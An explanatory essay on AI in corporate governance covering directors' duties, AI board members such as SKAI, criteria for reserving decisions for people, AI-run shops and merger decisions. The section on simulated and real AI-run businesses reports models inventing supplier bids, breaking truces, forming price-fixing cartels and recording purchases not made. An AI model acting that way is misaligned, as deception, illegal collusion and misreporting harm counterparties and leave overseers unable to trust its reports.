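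The known-unknown argument works well for a forecast. If the system predicts that 70% of northern customers will shop online, the directors can ask what happens if the true figure is 40%. It works less well for a recommendation, because "close the north" combines the forecast with a judgment about how much risk to take and what the northern staff are worth to the company. Directors who accept the whole recommendation leave that judgment to whoever set up the system. They would make more of the decision themselves if the system gave them only the forecast.

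German law also requires directors to check whether the advice they receive is plausible. In 2011 the country's highest civil court said that executives who had followed a law firm's wrong advice on issuing new shares should have made this check. Langenbucher describes it as comparing advice with one's own knowledge, experience and perhaps intuition. A director can question a lawyer whose answer seems implausible, but when the answer comes from a black box, she can't tell whether the system has made a mistake or detected something she missed. If she accepts only the answers that seem plausible, the system will mostly confirm what she already thought.

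### Do directors who follow a machine deserve deference?

Montagnani and Passador question the business judgment rule itself. They argue that courts defer to directors on the assumption that directors are the "primary authors" of their decisions, even the wrong ones. That assumption fails if a system that the directors neither understand nor question has shaped the result, and the rule would then protect directors who had not exercised their own judgment.

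They would keep deference for boards that can show real control over their systems, for instance through records of the discussion, a procedure for strange outputs and regular reviews by the board. They also want directors to disclose any interest in the systems themselves. For example, a director could have a supplier-rating model adjusted to favour a firm he partly owns, then present the model's ranking as neutral.

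Montagnani and Passador's argument is convincing about the twenty-minute decision to close the north, where the directors exercised hardly any judgment for a court to respect. It is weaker as a general argument, because courts have other reasons to defer to boards. Judges still know less about retailing than directors do, and shareholders still want boards to take risks. A judge also can't tell how an opaque algorithm reached its result any better than the board could. Some boards approved whatever the chief executive proposed long before AI. Montagnani and Passador consider reliance on algorithms different in kind, but the cases they compare it with are about human advisers with conflicts of interest. They also cite *Citigroup* (2009) as a sign that courts now examine how boards supervise, though the court dismissed most of the claims in that case.

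They rely heavily on the EU's AI Act as a model, though they accept that it doesn't regulate boards. They also warn that its paperwork could turn oversight into a formality. Their own remedy has the same weakness, since a company secretary can write "the board challenged the model's assumptions" in the minutes even if it didn't. A change to the proposal would be better evidence that the directors had made their own decision. For example, the retailer's directors could have asked to close five northern shops first and see where the customers went.

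### When refusing the machine is careless

In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. The company argued that most tug owners didn't supply radios either. The judges replied that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Helleringer and Möslein expect something similar for boards, and call it the *AI judgment rule*. Directors must act on an informed basis, and AI can analyse more data than people can, so a decision made without it may stop counting as reasonably informed, especially as the tools become cheaper and more accurate. Montagnani and Passador also think failing to use a tool could become a breach of duty once the tool is standard in the industry. Bell quotes the law professor Patrick O'Malley, who thinks courts should ask whether directors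 had used "all potential value-added generative AI tools".

Bell points out that expecting directors to consult "all" information is too much, since nobody can do so and boards often have to decide quickly. He would ask whether they had enough reliable information. He suggests that a director first form her own view and then ask whether she needs to check it with a suitable AI program. This would matter most for decisions that involve large amounts of data. Helleringer and Möslein also accept that directors may weigh the cost of information against its value.

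The case for a duty to use AI depends on whether the tool improves the decision in question, whereas a radio gave every tug the same warning. Helleringer and Möslein cite Coca-Cola, which reported a 189% rise in sales from marketing based on data and AI. That figure must concern something much narrower than the company's total sales, which have plainly not almost tripled, and marketing campaigns aren't board decisions. In the Nvidia experiment, executives who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than they had made alone.

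Helleringer and Möslein recognise these limits. Statistical systems work best in stable conditions with plenty of past data, and are of little help when an unprecedented political crisis cuts off a supplier. Even for hiring executives, where past cases exist, they cite research that left 70% of the variation in performance unexplained. A duty to use AI is therefore easiest to defend for the parts of a decision with a lot of comparable data. The retailer's directors could be careless if they failed to have software compare sales at all sixty northern shops, but not if they decided for themselves whether the company should leave the north.

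A duty to consult the machine could also make its advice harder to reject. If directors overrule the system and lose money, claimants will have a record of its advice against the decision. Bell expects lawsuits to produce an "avalanche" of demands for directors' exchanges with AI. A cautious director may follow the system because that looks safer, just as a reviewer approves whatever she can't be blamed for approving. The business judgment rule protects informed decisions that turn out badly, so it should prevent this, but only if judges accept a good reason for rejecting the machine's advice as readily as a good reason for following it.

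### Machines with a seat on the board

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes a headhunter who knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he calls this "very uncommon". In a survey by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

The earliest well-known example is VITAL, a program that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures put on its board in 2014 to help choose life science investments. Bell reports that it had observer status, without a vote, and was never legally a director. Newspapers called it the world's first artificial intelligence director, though people would not now call it AI.

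VITAL still had more power than some directors with a vote. The firm's managing director said that the board had agreed to make no "positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital". The human directors could reject an investment that VITAL's analysis supported, but they couldn't approve one without that support. Bell calls this essentially a veto and finds it hard to reconcile with a board that decides collectively.

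In Australia, a person or company whose wishes a board habitually follows can count as a *shadow director* and owe a director's duties. Bell concludes that software can't be a shadow director, because it has no legal personality. Under a law like that, a person with VITAL's veto might have had to answer for how they used it, but because VITAL was software, only the directors who had agreed to the veto could answer for it.

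Aiden Insight has a more modest position at International Holding Company, a large investment group in Abu Dhabi. The company created the post of "Board Observer" for it in 2024, according to a stock exchange notice quoted in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025). The system follows the directors' discussion and offers analysis and suggestions as they talk. As an observer, it isn't a director and has no vote, so the law treats its suggestions like those of any other adviser, except that the system isn't a person.

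Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went furthest. In September 2025 the government, its only shareholder, appointed a system called SKAI to the board. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights" that analyses the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) records SKAI's first meeting, on 17 October, chaired by the prime minister. Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items".

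The vote probably had no legal force. Ospanov, writing for a Kazakh law firm, points out that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund replied to an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board, but that law contains no separate rule about who can be a director. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator also considers the appointment unlawful, and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

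Nothing published shows that SKAI's vote changed a result either. The dates in *Board of Directors*, a page of Samruk-Kazyna's report for 2025, suggest that six people sat on the board at the time of that first meeting, so a seventh vote could have mattered only if they were closely divided. The page lists SKAI as one of eight members at the end of the year. It labels four of them independent, but not SKAI, although the fund had told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director.

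The uncertainty could still be expensive, because the board decides on share issues, large borrowings and the sale of big stakes in other companies. A shareholder can ask a court to cancel a decision that the board took unlawfully and that harms the shareholder or the company. A director who was absent or voted against the decision can sue over a breach of procedure. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part. He also asks who signs SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing. If an employee signs it, a court might treat this as delegating a director's work, which Kazakh law forbids. As an observer, SKAI could have given the fund the same analysis without creating these grounds for a lawsuit.

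## By what test should a decision be reserved for people?

A *reserved decision* is one that a law or a company's rules allow only named people or bodies to take. In Delaware, for example, only a company's directors can declare a dividend. Most boards also keep a list of matters that managers must bring to them, such as contracts above a certain value. These lists were written mostly to stop managers from committing the company to too much. A good reason for keeping a decision from managers may not justify keeping it from software, so reserving decisions for people needs separate arguments, of which five are common.

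### Answering for a decision or for a policy

A person can answer for a policy without making each decision under it. If the retailer's operations director decides that a shop closes after six loss-making quarters, she can explain every closure that follows, including those she never heard about. This counts against the most familiar argument for reserving decisions for people, the one behind the IBM maxim. In that argument, a person must make each important decision because somebody must be accountable for it and software can't be.

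Not every policy works like this. Suppose her policy is to close whichever shop the system recommends. When an employee asks why his shop closed, she can explain why she trusted the system but not why it recommended his shop. A policy can therefore replace a decision only if explaining the policy also explains the result. Where no such policy exists, somebody has to work out the reasons for the particular case, and it should be the person who will have to defend them.

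### Ranking what matters

Some decisions depend on how much weight to give to profit, jobs and safety. No forecast can supply those weights, and only certain people, usually the owners and the directors they elect, have the authority to set them. So it seems those people must make the decisions.

But they can state the weights in advance. Suppose the retailer's board decides that keeping one job is worth *w* pounds a year to it. It then closes a shop that loses *L* pounds a year and employs *J* people only if

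*L* > *wJ*

Keeping open a shop that loses £300,000 and employs 15 people costs £20,000 per job. The board will close the shop if it sets *w* at £15,000 and keep it open if it sets *w* at £25,000. The software only has to forecast the loss, because the board has already made the value judgment for all three hundred shops.

A formula that gives every lost job the same weight works only if that weight suits every case. Fifteen lost jobs in a city probably do less harm per job than four hundred in a town with no other large employer. Directors also find out what they care about by looking at real cases. They could test the formula on ten past closures and compare its results with what they decided at the time. If the results differ on three, either the formula leaves something out or the directors were inconsistent, and they should find out which before they automate anything.

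People should set the ranking however good the software becomes, because the right to set it comes from authority, not skill. A consultant doesn't acquire the directors' powers by being right more often than they are, and neither does a program. Owners and legislators could decide to give a program those powers, as Kazakhstan's government tried to do with SKAI. They would then be choosing who governs the company, and a record of accurate forecasts isn't enough to settle that choice.

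### Decisions that come up once a decade

A company should let a system decide alone only if the system's record shows that it is reliable. A record needs many similar cases, and some decisions hardly ever come up. If a system has made *n* decisions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

with 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 faultless price changes, the limit is 1%. After ten faultless factory closures, it is 26%.

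The formula applies to people too, which is a problem for this argument. If an executive has closed two factories and was right both times, her record does not rule out an error rate as high as 78%. She also has other experience, such as years of dealing with unions and councils, but a language model has learned from accounts of far more closures than she has seen.

Simulation can add to a system's experience. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), AI agents manage the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months, long enough to include booms and recessions. An agent could go through more recessions in a few weeks than a finance director does in a career, though only the kinds that the simulation's designers thought of. The rarity of a case is therefore a reason to prefer a person only if someone can show that the system handles unusual cases worse than people do.

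### What the people affected can claim

An employee who may lose her job is arguably entitled to have her case decided by someone who understands what losing a job means. As far as anyone knows, software doesn't understand this, so a person should decide.

An employee may prefer the more accurate decision, even if software makes it. Suppose a company has to dismiss 500 people, and its managers would choose the wrong person 6% of the time and its software 2%. If the managers choose, 30 people lose their jobs by mistake instead of 10. It would be hard to persuade the 20 additional people that the company showed them more respect by having managers decide.

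Besides an accurate result, the employee wants reasons and a chance to put her side to someone who can change it. She has grounds to want these even if the result is right. A company can provide them without having a person make every selection, for example by holding a hearing before any dismissal takes effect. Since the claim to reasons and a chance to respond is hers, she could also give it up.

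When hundreds of jobs are at stake, EU law gives employees a similar claim as a group. An employer that plans collective redundancies must consult the workers' representatives in good time about ways to avoid the dismissals or reduce their number, with a view to reaching an agreement. However accurate the employer's automated system is, the consultation is pointless unless someone on the employer's side can change the plan.

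### Acts that nobody can undo

A company can let software set prices because it can correct a wrong price the next day. It cannot undo the demolition of a factory, so it has to catch any mistake in that decision beforehand. The usual conclusion is that a person must approve decisions that cannot be reversed.

That conclusion assumes the person would catch the mistake, and the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect that. A month's delay, a small trial or a second system built by someone else might catch more mistakes. Waiting can do permanent harm too. If a food company can't withdraw a contaminated batch until a director approves, some customers will eat it in the meantime.

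Errors are more serious when a decision can't be reversed, but irreversibility isn't evidence of whether people or software would make fewer of them. It does suggest dividing some decisions so that software may take the steps the company can reverse and people take the rest.

### A test in four questions

The remaining parts of these arguments amount to four questions. A person or a board should make the decision if the answer to any of them is yes.

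1. *Authority*: Does the law or the company's constitution give this decision to particular people?
2. *Answerability*: Is the case one that no policy, set in advance by someone who will answer for it, could explain?
3. *A hearing*: Do the people it affects have a claim to put their case, before it takes effect, to someone who can change it?
4. *Accuracy*: Do people decide such cases better than the system does, counting unusual cases and the cost of each kind of mistake?

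If nobody knows the answer about accuracy, the company should compare the two before it changes who decides.

| Decision | Grounds for a human decision | Who should decide | Could better software change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily pricing | None, once people have set limits on prices, on rises in an emergency and on dealings with rivals | The system, within those limits | Yes, people could widen the limits |
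| Closing a site | None for a small shop if a policy explains the closure; answerability for a town's main employer | The system for small shops, the board for large sites | Yes for small shops, hardly for large sites |
| Mass dismissals | Answerability and a hearing | Named executives, after consultation | No, though it could improve the forecasts |
| Appointing a chief executive | Authority, answerability and too few cases for a record | The board | No |
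| Paying a dividend | Authority | The board, perhaps using a formula | No, but a change in the law could |
| Halting an unsafe product | Usually none for halting; answerability for restarting | The system or any responsible employee may halt; a named person restarts | Yes, by reducing false alarms |

A site closure that puts many people out of work also counts as a mass dismissal. The retailer could use a formula to choose the shop beside the roadworks for closure, but would still have to talk to the forty employees before dismissing them.

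The dividend is probably the easiest of the six decisions to automate. A board could resolve to pay out 40% of each year's profit as long as the company can still pay its debts, and a spreadsheet could apply that rule. But Delaware law gives the decision to the directors and makes them personally liable if they negligently pay an unlawful dividend, and the company's charter can't exempt them. Without those laws, there would be little reason to reserve the decision for people.

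Halting a product is the clearest case for dividing a decision between a system and a person. If stopping a food production line by mistake costs £50,000 and selling a contaminated batch costs £10 million, the company should stop the line whenever the chance of contamination is above about 0.5%. Few managers would stop it on so small a chance, so the system shouldn't have to wait for their approval. A person should decide when to restart, because somebody has to answer for accepting the remaining danger. This division doesn't suit products such as medicines, where a withdrawal can harm the patients who depend on them. A person should then decide both whether to stop and whether to restart, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

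### Machines that have run a business

In a 2024 Cambridge study, 344 people played a game in which they ran a car company and tried to raise its market value before a virtual board fired them. AI did better than people on profitability and market share but worse when something unpredictable happened, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024).

The comparison was much smaller than that number suggests. According to the researchers' own article, reposted on The Lowdown Blog as *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), they compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with only four people: the two best students and two executives. GPT-4o also did badly at keeping its job. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, said it was "not very good at handling abrupt changes", Entrepreneur reports. This is some evidence that GPT-4o handled rare events poorly, but newer models have long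 since overtaken it.

In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, researchers at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD later had groups of people and a team of AI agents discuss the same business case, while evaluators rated them on eight criteria. The AI board did significantly better on several, including the quality of its decision and its use of evidence. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data. Experts found the AI board weaker at building trust and showing empathy. However, a good rating for a discussion doesn't show that the decision would have worked, whereas simulated businesses at least produce financial results.

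In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It must bargain with suppliers, handle late deliveries and answer complaints. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times as much, though this is Andon Labs' estimate and not the result of a person playing.

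The models also broke rules to make money. When several competed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations.

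An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, joined fewer cartels than its predecessors, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) records no deception by it. It also made less money, but results from one model are not enough to establish that honesty was the reason. These results matter for daily pricing because a company that tells its software only to maximise the balance has left out some of its own preferences, since few directors would knowingly choose an illegal cartel over a smaller profit.

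A company may not need a language model for this work. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight language models and a program that followed fixed rules ran competing simulated companies for 500 days. Over 24 runs each, the program ranked fourth of the nine and never went bankrupt. Results from a single simulated market can also mislead. *CEO-Bench* (2026) gives each of 16 models a simulated company with a million dollars to run for 500 days. All three of a model's runs start from the same random seed, so a high score might partly reflect one favourable set of events.

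Real shops have been harder to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind.

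Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, from December 2025, describes a better result. Newer models, more tools and a rule to check prices and delivery times before quoting them largely ended the shopkeeper's loss-making weeks. Anthropic also added an AI "CEO", which helped little. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because it ran on the same model. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that another employee was the new chief executive.

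Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than AI. That is hard to reconcile with his company's own $63,000 estimate, unless the simulated business is much harder to run than the real one. He also said the AI does better when the business is simpler. In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, an agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and bought everything the night before the event.

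Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. It gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The founders wanted to learn "how much autonomy an A.I. can responsibly hold", according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a later visitor who found $60,000 of the money left. A $62,000 loss would leave only $38,000, so either the two figures measure different things or one is wrong.

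Luna, an AI store manager, approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and posted an employee's salary where colleagues could read it. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

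A café in Stockholm run by Google's Gemini had a similar problem. By May 2026 it had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. The agent kept forgetting what it had already ordered.

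The losses are weak evidence that people would have done better, because new shops often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs ran no identical shop with a person in charge. The AI manager's forgetting is stronger evidence, because a manager who can't remember last month's orders or her own rules will do badly in any shop. But better memory tools may fix this quickly, as better tools and procedures improved the office shop within months.

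### A fixed list or a moving boundary

Some people want a permanent list of decisions that no machine may make, while others expect the boundary to move as systems improve. Petersson told Fortune that AI could already replace the people running a vending machine company, and guessed that it could do so at a company like Walmart in about two years and in healthcare in about five. Fasken, a Canadian law firm, summarises articles that forecast a change in directors' duties too, in which courts would look less at each decision a board makes with AI and more at how the company designed the system that produces them. Fasken adds that Delaware has begun work on a law for a new kind of business that AI agents would manage.

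The case for a permanent list of decisions reserved for people usually starts from accountability. In *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, Henderson and Smith write that "you can't automate accountability." They want boards to ask how managers assign accountability for AI's work to particular people or departments. That is sensible, but it doesn't determine which decisions belong on the list, since a named person can be accountable for a pricing system as well as for an individual price.

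Those who expect the boundary to move are right about accuracy and rarity. If a manager is kept in charge of small closures only because she predicts local sales better than the software does, that reason disappears once the software predicts them better. A fixed list of reserved decisions would then preserve her mistakes. But better predictions don't give a program the authority to appoint a chief executive, or give employees someone on the company's side who can agree to save their jobs. Somebody would also still have to answer for an unusual closure. A system that reliably explained its reasons would help that person, but she would still have to adopt the reasons as her own.

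A company could deal with both by writing the reason for each reserved decision next to it on the list. A reason such as "The law gives this to the board" can stay until the law changes, but "Our buyers still forecast demand better" needs a date for someone to check it again. Without written reasons, reserved decisions will probably pass to the automated system by habit, as managers stop reading recommendations that are usually right.

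Petersson suggests getting the evidence by letting an AI run a "shadow copy" of the company and seeing where it fails. This would work well for demand forecasts, which the company can compare with actual sales, but less well for shop closures. If managers keep open a shop that the system would have closed, nobody can observe what closing it would have done.

Naming a person on a list also doesn't ensure that they make the decision. Korn Ferry's *Is AI or the CEO Making Decisions?* describes an acquisition in which the numbers were good and the identifiable risks small, but the directors couldn't tell whether the chief executive or the AI had made the choice. They could start by asking her what would have made her reject the deal.

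## Which parts of a merger should people decide?

A merger takes months and involves many separate decisions, so asking whether a chief executive or an AI chose it is too simple. Somebody picks the target, values it, checks its contracts and agrees a price. The directors then approve the deal, shareholders usually vote on it, and managers combine the two businesses. The law reserves some of these steps for people, but other steps may affect the outcome more.

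Suppose the retailer with three hundred shops is thinking of buying a rival chain.

### Finding a target

By 2026, software could read company accounts, news and trade registers and rank hundreds of possible acquisition targets in an afternoon. Most claims about how good these rankings are come from firms that sell the software.

An older study gives a reason for caution. In 1986 Krishna Palepu of Harvard tested a statistical model on 1,117 companies, 30 of which were takeover targets. The model picked out 24 of the 30, but also 601 companies that weren't targets. Today's models have far more data and probably do better, but takeovers are still rare, so false candidates will easily outnumber real ones. Palepu's model also predicted only whether a company would attract a bid, not whether it was worth buying.

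Software can draw up the list of possible acquisitions, because unsuitable candidates do little harm when an analyst can remove them in a morning. But the directors first have to decide whether the company should buy anything. If a retailer's manager asks a program which rival is best to buy, it will probably name one, even if the retailer would do better to repair its own shops.

### How one assumption changes the value

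Analysts often value a company by forecasting its cash flows and *discounting* them, which means counting later money for less because it is delayed and uncertain. If next year's cash flow is *C*, it grows at a rate *g* for ever, and the discount rate is *r*, the value is

*C*/(1 + *r*) + *C*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *C*/(*r* − *g*)

as long as *r* is larger than *g*.

Suppose the rival should produce £100 million next year. Discounted at 9% and growing at 3%, its cash flow is worth 100/(0.09 − 0.03), or about £1,667 million. At 4% growth it is worth £2,000 million. One percentage point has raised the value by 20%, though nothing about the shops has changed. The discount rate matters just as much:

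| Discount rate | Value at 3% growth | Value at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | £2,000m | £2,500m |
| 9% | £1,667m | £2,000m |
| 10% | £1,429m | £1,667m |

A sensible analyst could defend any of these six values, and the highest is 75% above the lowest. Most real valuations forecast the first five or ten years separately and use the formula only for later years, but those years often make up most of the total value.

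Better software can't find the right growth rate in the rival's own accounts. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, telling an average of 3% from one of 4% with 95% confidence would take about (1.96 × 10)², or 384, years of data. Comparing the rival with thousands of other companies, which software can do, helps rule out implausible assumptions. But choosing between 3% and 4% still means guessing how this chain will do in the future, and language models given past share returns extrapolated trends too much.

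Whoever sets the growth rate therefore makes much of the decision. The directors can make that part of the decision themselves by starting from the price and working out the growth it requires. If the seller wants £1,800 million and the discount rate is 9%, the chain has to grow by at least 0.09 − 100/1,800, or about 3.4%, a year to be worth the price. Directors who know little about valuation models may still know whether a chain of shops can grow that fast.

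In November 2021 the board of Activision Blizzard, which makes the *Call of Duty* games, approved a long-range plan that implied a share value of $84 with no growth and $113 or $128 in two growth scenarios. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the company to Microsoft for $95 a share. *Activision II’s New Lessons and Important Reminders for Boards* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2025) values the deal at $69 billion.

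Some shareholders sued, and Chancellor McCormick (2025) sets out their allegations in *Sjunde AP-Fonden v. Activision Blizzard, Inc.* She had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. The shareholders alleged that managers lowered the forecasts six weeks after the board had approved the plan, citing the "passage of time", and lowered them again in January after a poor quarter. They also alleged that the company's bankers based their analysis of Microsoft's first offer on the December forecasts. If this is right, a flawless valuation program would have done no better than the bankers, because it would have started from the same forecasts.

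### Checking the contracts

In *due diligence*, a buyer examines the target's contracts, accounts and lawsuits before signing. Some independent evidence supports using AI tools for this work. In February 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared several legal AI products with lawyers. The best products beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents, but the lawyers were better at marking up changes to a contract. The suppliers had volunteered to take part, and newer models have since replaced the ones used in those products.

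Suppose the rival has 400 leases, and the software flags 12 as letting the landlord end the lease if the chain changes owner. Lawyers then read 60 of the other 388, chosen at random, and find no such clause. They still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that 17 of the 388 contain one. The lawyers should therefore read the leases of the most profitable shops themselves.

Someone also has to decide what a finding means for the deal. The 12 leases could justify a lower price, a call to the landlords before signing, or no deal at all. Some problems aren't in the files. A program can count the complaints in a personnel folder, but staff may tell an interviewer about problems that nobody wrote down.

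### Agreeing a price

According to the complaint, Activision's chief executive, Robert Kotick, told Microsoft on 28 November 2021 that the board would consider $90 to $105 a share. The board hadn't authorised this, and most directors didn't yet know about the talks. Kotick and three other directors had based the range on past share prices, analysts' estimates and the valuations of similar companies, not on the plan. Microsoft agreed the next day to negotiate within that range. The board could still refuse the deal, but it would have struggled to ask for $113.

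A negotiating program that quoted a range would constrain the board in the same way. It might also lie, as Opus 5 did about supplier bids in the vending test, and a seller who invents a rival bidder may be committing fraud. Software can suggest offers and predict replies, but the board should set the limit, and a named person should approve each offer before it goes out. That approval should cover terms such as earnouts, since an earnout gave Krafton a reason to hold back the studio it had bought.

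### What the directors must have before them

The Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* (section 251) requires the board of each merging company to approve the merger agreement and declare it advisable. McCormick points out that a board can't delegate approval of the agreement's terms to a committee of its own directors, so it would be strange if the board could delegate that approval to software.

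Under the section, the board itself must approve the agreement, but it can leave the calculations to others. An agreement's terms may depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body", if the agreement clearly explains how those facts affect the terms. The directors could approve a price formula and have a program apply it to the accounts on the closing date. A clause that set the price at whatever the program recommended might also fit the section's wording, but the directors would find it hard to explain how they had judged an unknown price advisable.

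On 17 January 2022 Activision's board approved a draft agreement. The draft lacked several items, including the amount that shareholders would receive, the charter of the surviving company, and a disclosure letter that it mentioned 45 times, according to the law firm Morris James (2024). It also left open what dividends Activision could pay while regulators reviewed the deal. The board gave that question to three directors, but Kotick allegedly settled it with Microsoft's chief executive.

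In February 2024 McCormick ruled that the shareholders could pursue their claim that this approval broke section 251. She held that a board must have at least an "essentially complete" agreement in front of it when it approves a merger. In a passage that JD Supra quotes, she asked how directors could declare a merger advisable without reviewing its essential terms. National Law Review's *Delaware Court of Chancery Puts Practitioners on Notice Regarding Voting Formalities* notes that the agreement need not be "execution ready".

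The ruling surprised many merger lawyers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Activision Blizzard II* (2025), and the state changed its law within months. Under section 147 of the Delaware Code, a board may approve an agreement in "final form or in substantially final form", and may ratify it later to remove doubt. According to the synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), every material term must either be in the document or be something the directors can determine from information "presented to or known by the board". Disclosure schedules, which list exceptions to a company's promises about itself, no longer need the board's formal approval. The new rules didn't apply to lawsuits already under way, so Activision and Microsoft asked the court to validate their merger, and it did.

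Officers could now use software to draft the schedules, and directors could read an AI summary of a long agreement. If the summary left out an important term, the approval might still be valid because the term was in the agreement itself. But the General Assembly left directors' other duties unchanged, so directors could satisfy section 147 and still fail to inform themselves.

### Selling a company in two hours

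In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railway-car leasing company Trans Union, looked for a buyer without consulting his board. He was close to retirement, and he settled on a price of $55 a share. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Horsey, 1985), the majority opinion of Delaware's Supreme Court, traces that figure to the finance department's rough sums on a *leveraged buy-out*, in which a buyer borrows most of the price and repays it from the company's own cash. By its estimate, a buy-out would be "very easy" at $50 a share and "very difficult" at $60. Van Gorkom had the controller test $55, then proposed it to the investor Jay Pritzker, although nobody had worked out what Trans Union was worth.

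Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called the directors to a meeting on a Saturday without telling most of them why, and spoke for twenty minutes. They had no documents to study because the agreement arrived too late. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, and no director asked why or asked to see his study. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the opera season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

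The Supreme Court held the directors grossly negligent, reversing the trial judge, who had accepted their defence. That defence was respectable, since they knew the company well, four of them ran other companies, and Pritzker was offering far more than the market price of about $38. But the high premium proved little, because the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued the company. They could rely on their officers' reports only if those reports bore on the decision and deserved "good faith, not blind, reliance".

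The calculations behind the $55 price estimated how much debt the company could repay, not what it was worth. A manager could mislead a board in the same way by using software to calculate what a buyer could finance and presenting the output as a valuation. Directors could discover this by asking what the software had calculated, even if they didn't understand the model.

Charter exemptions now make directors much less likely to pay damages for such carelessness. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Law Updates* describes a later case in which a court found gross negligence but dismissed the claims because of such an exemption, and wouldn't treat the same conduct as bad faith. Shareholders therefore try to prove a bad motive. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the Activision shareholders say Kotick rushed the sale to keep his job and $400 million of benefits. In October 2025, McCormick let their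 main claim against him and the other directors proceed.

### Letters that call a price fair

Trans Union's lawyer had told the directors that the law didn't require a *fairness opinion*, a letter in which a bank states that a price is fair from a financial point of view. Horsey agreed, but the directors had lost the case without one, and few boards wanted to take the same risk. The law professor Daniel Fischel predicted in 1985 that companies would no longer make such deals without a letter from an outside adviser, and he was largely right. In the mergers that Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song studied in 2009, 80% of the companies being bought had obtained a fairness opinion, as had 37% of the buyers.

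A bank usually relies on the managers' forecasts without checking them, and doesn't claim that the price is the best available. The range it considers fair can also be wide. If a bank accepted all six values for the rival chain, it could call any price between £1,429 million and £2,500 million fair.

In 1989 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Marcel Kahan argued that this freedom is dangerous because banks have reasons to please the managers who hire them. Part of an adviser's fee often depends on the deal going through. Allen & Co., a bank, told Activision's board that it hadn't worked for Activision or Microsoft in the previous two years, and that two senior members of its team each had over $1 million invested in Microsoft. According to the complaint, the bank didn't mention that in 2012 it had advised an investment vehicle owned by Kotick and the chairman on a purchase of Activision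 shares. The board found no material conflict.

Kisgen and his colleagues found that buyers who obtained a fairness opinion paid lower premiums, though their share prices did worse when they announced the deal. Matthew Cain and David Denis reported in 2013 that banks advising buyers valued the target more highly than banks advising sellers did. These are correlations, but they suggest that the opinions contain some real analysis and also lean towards what the client wants.

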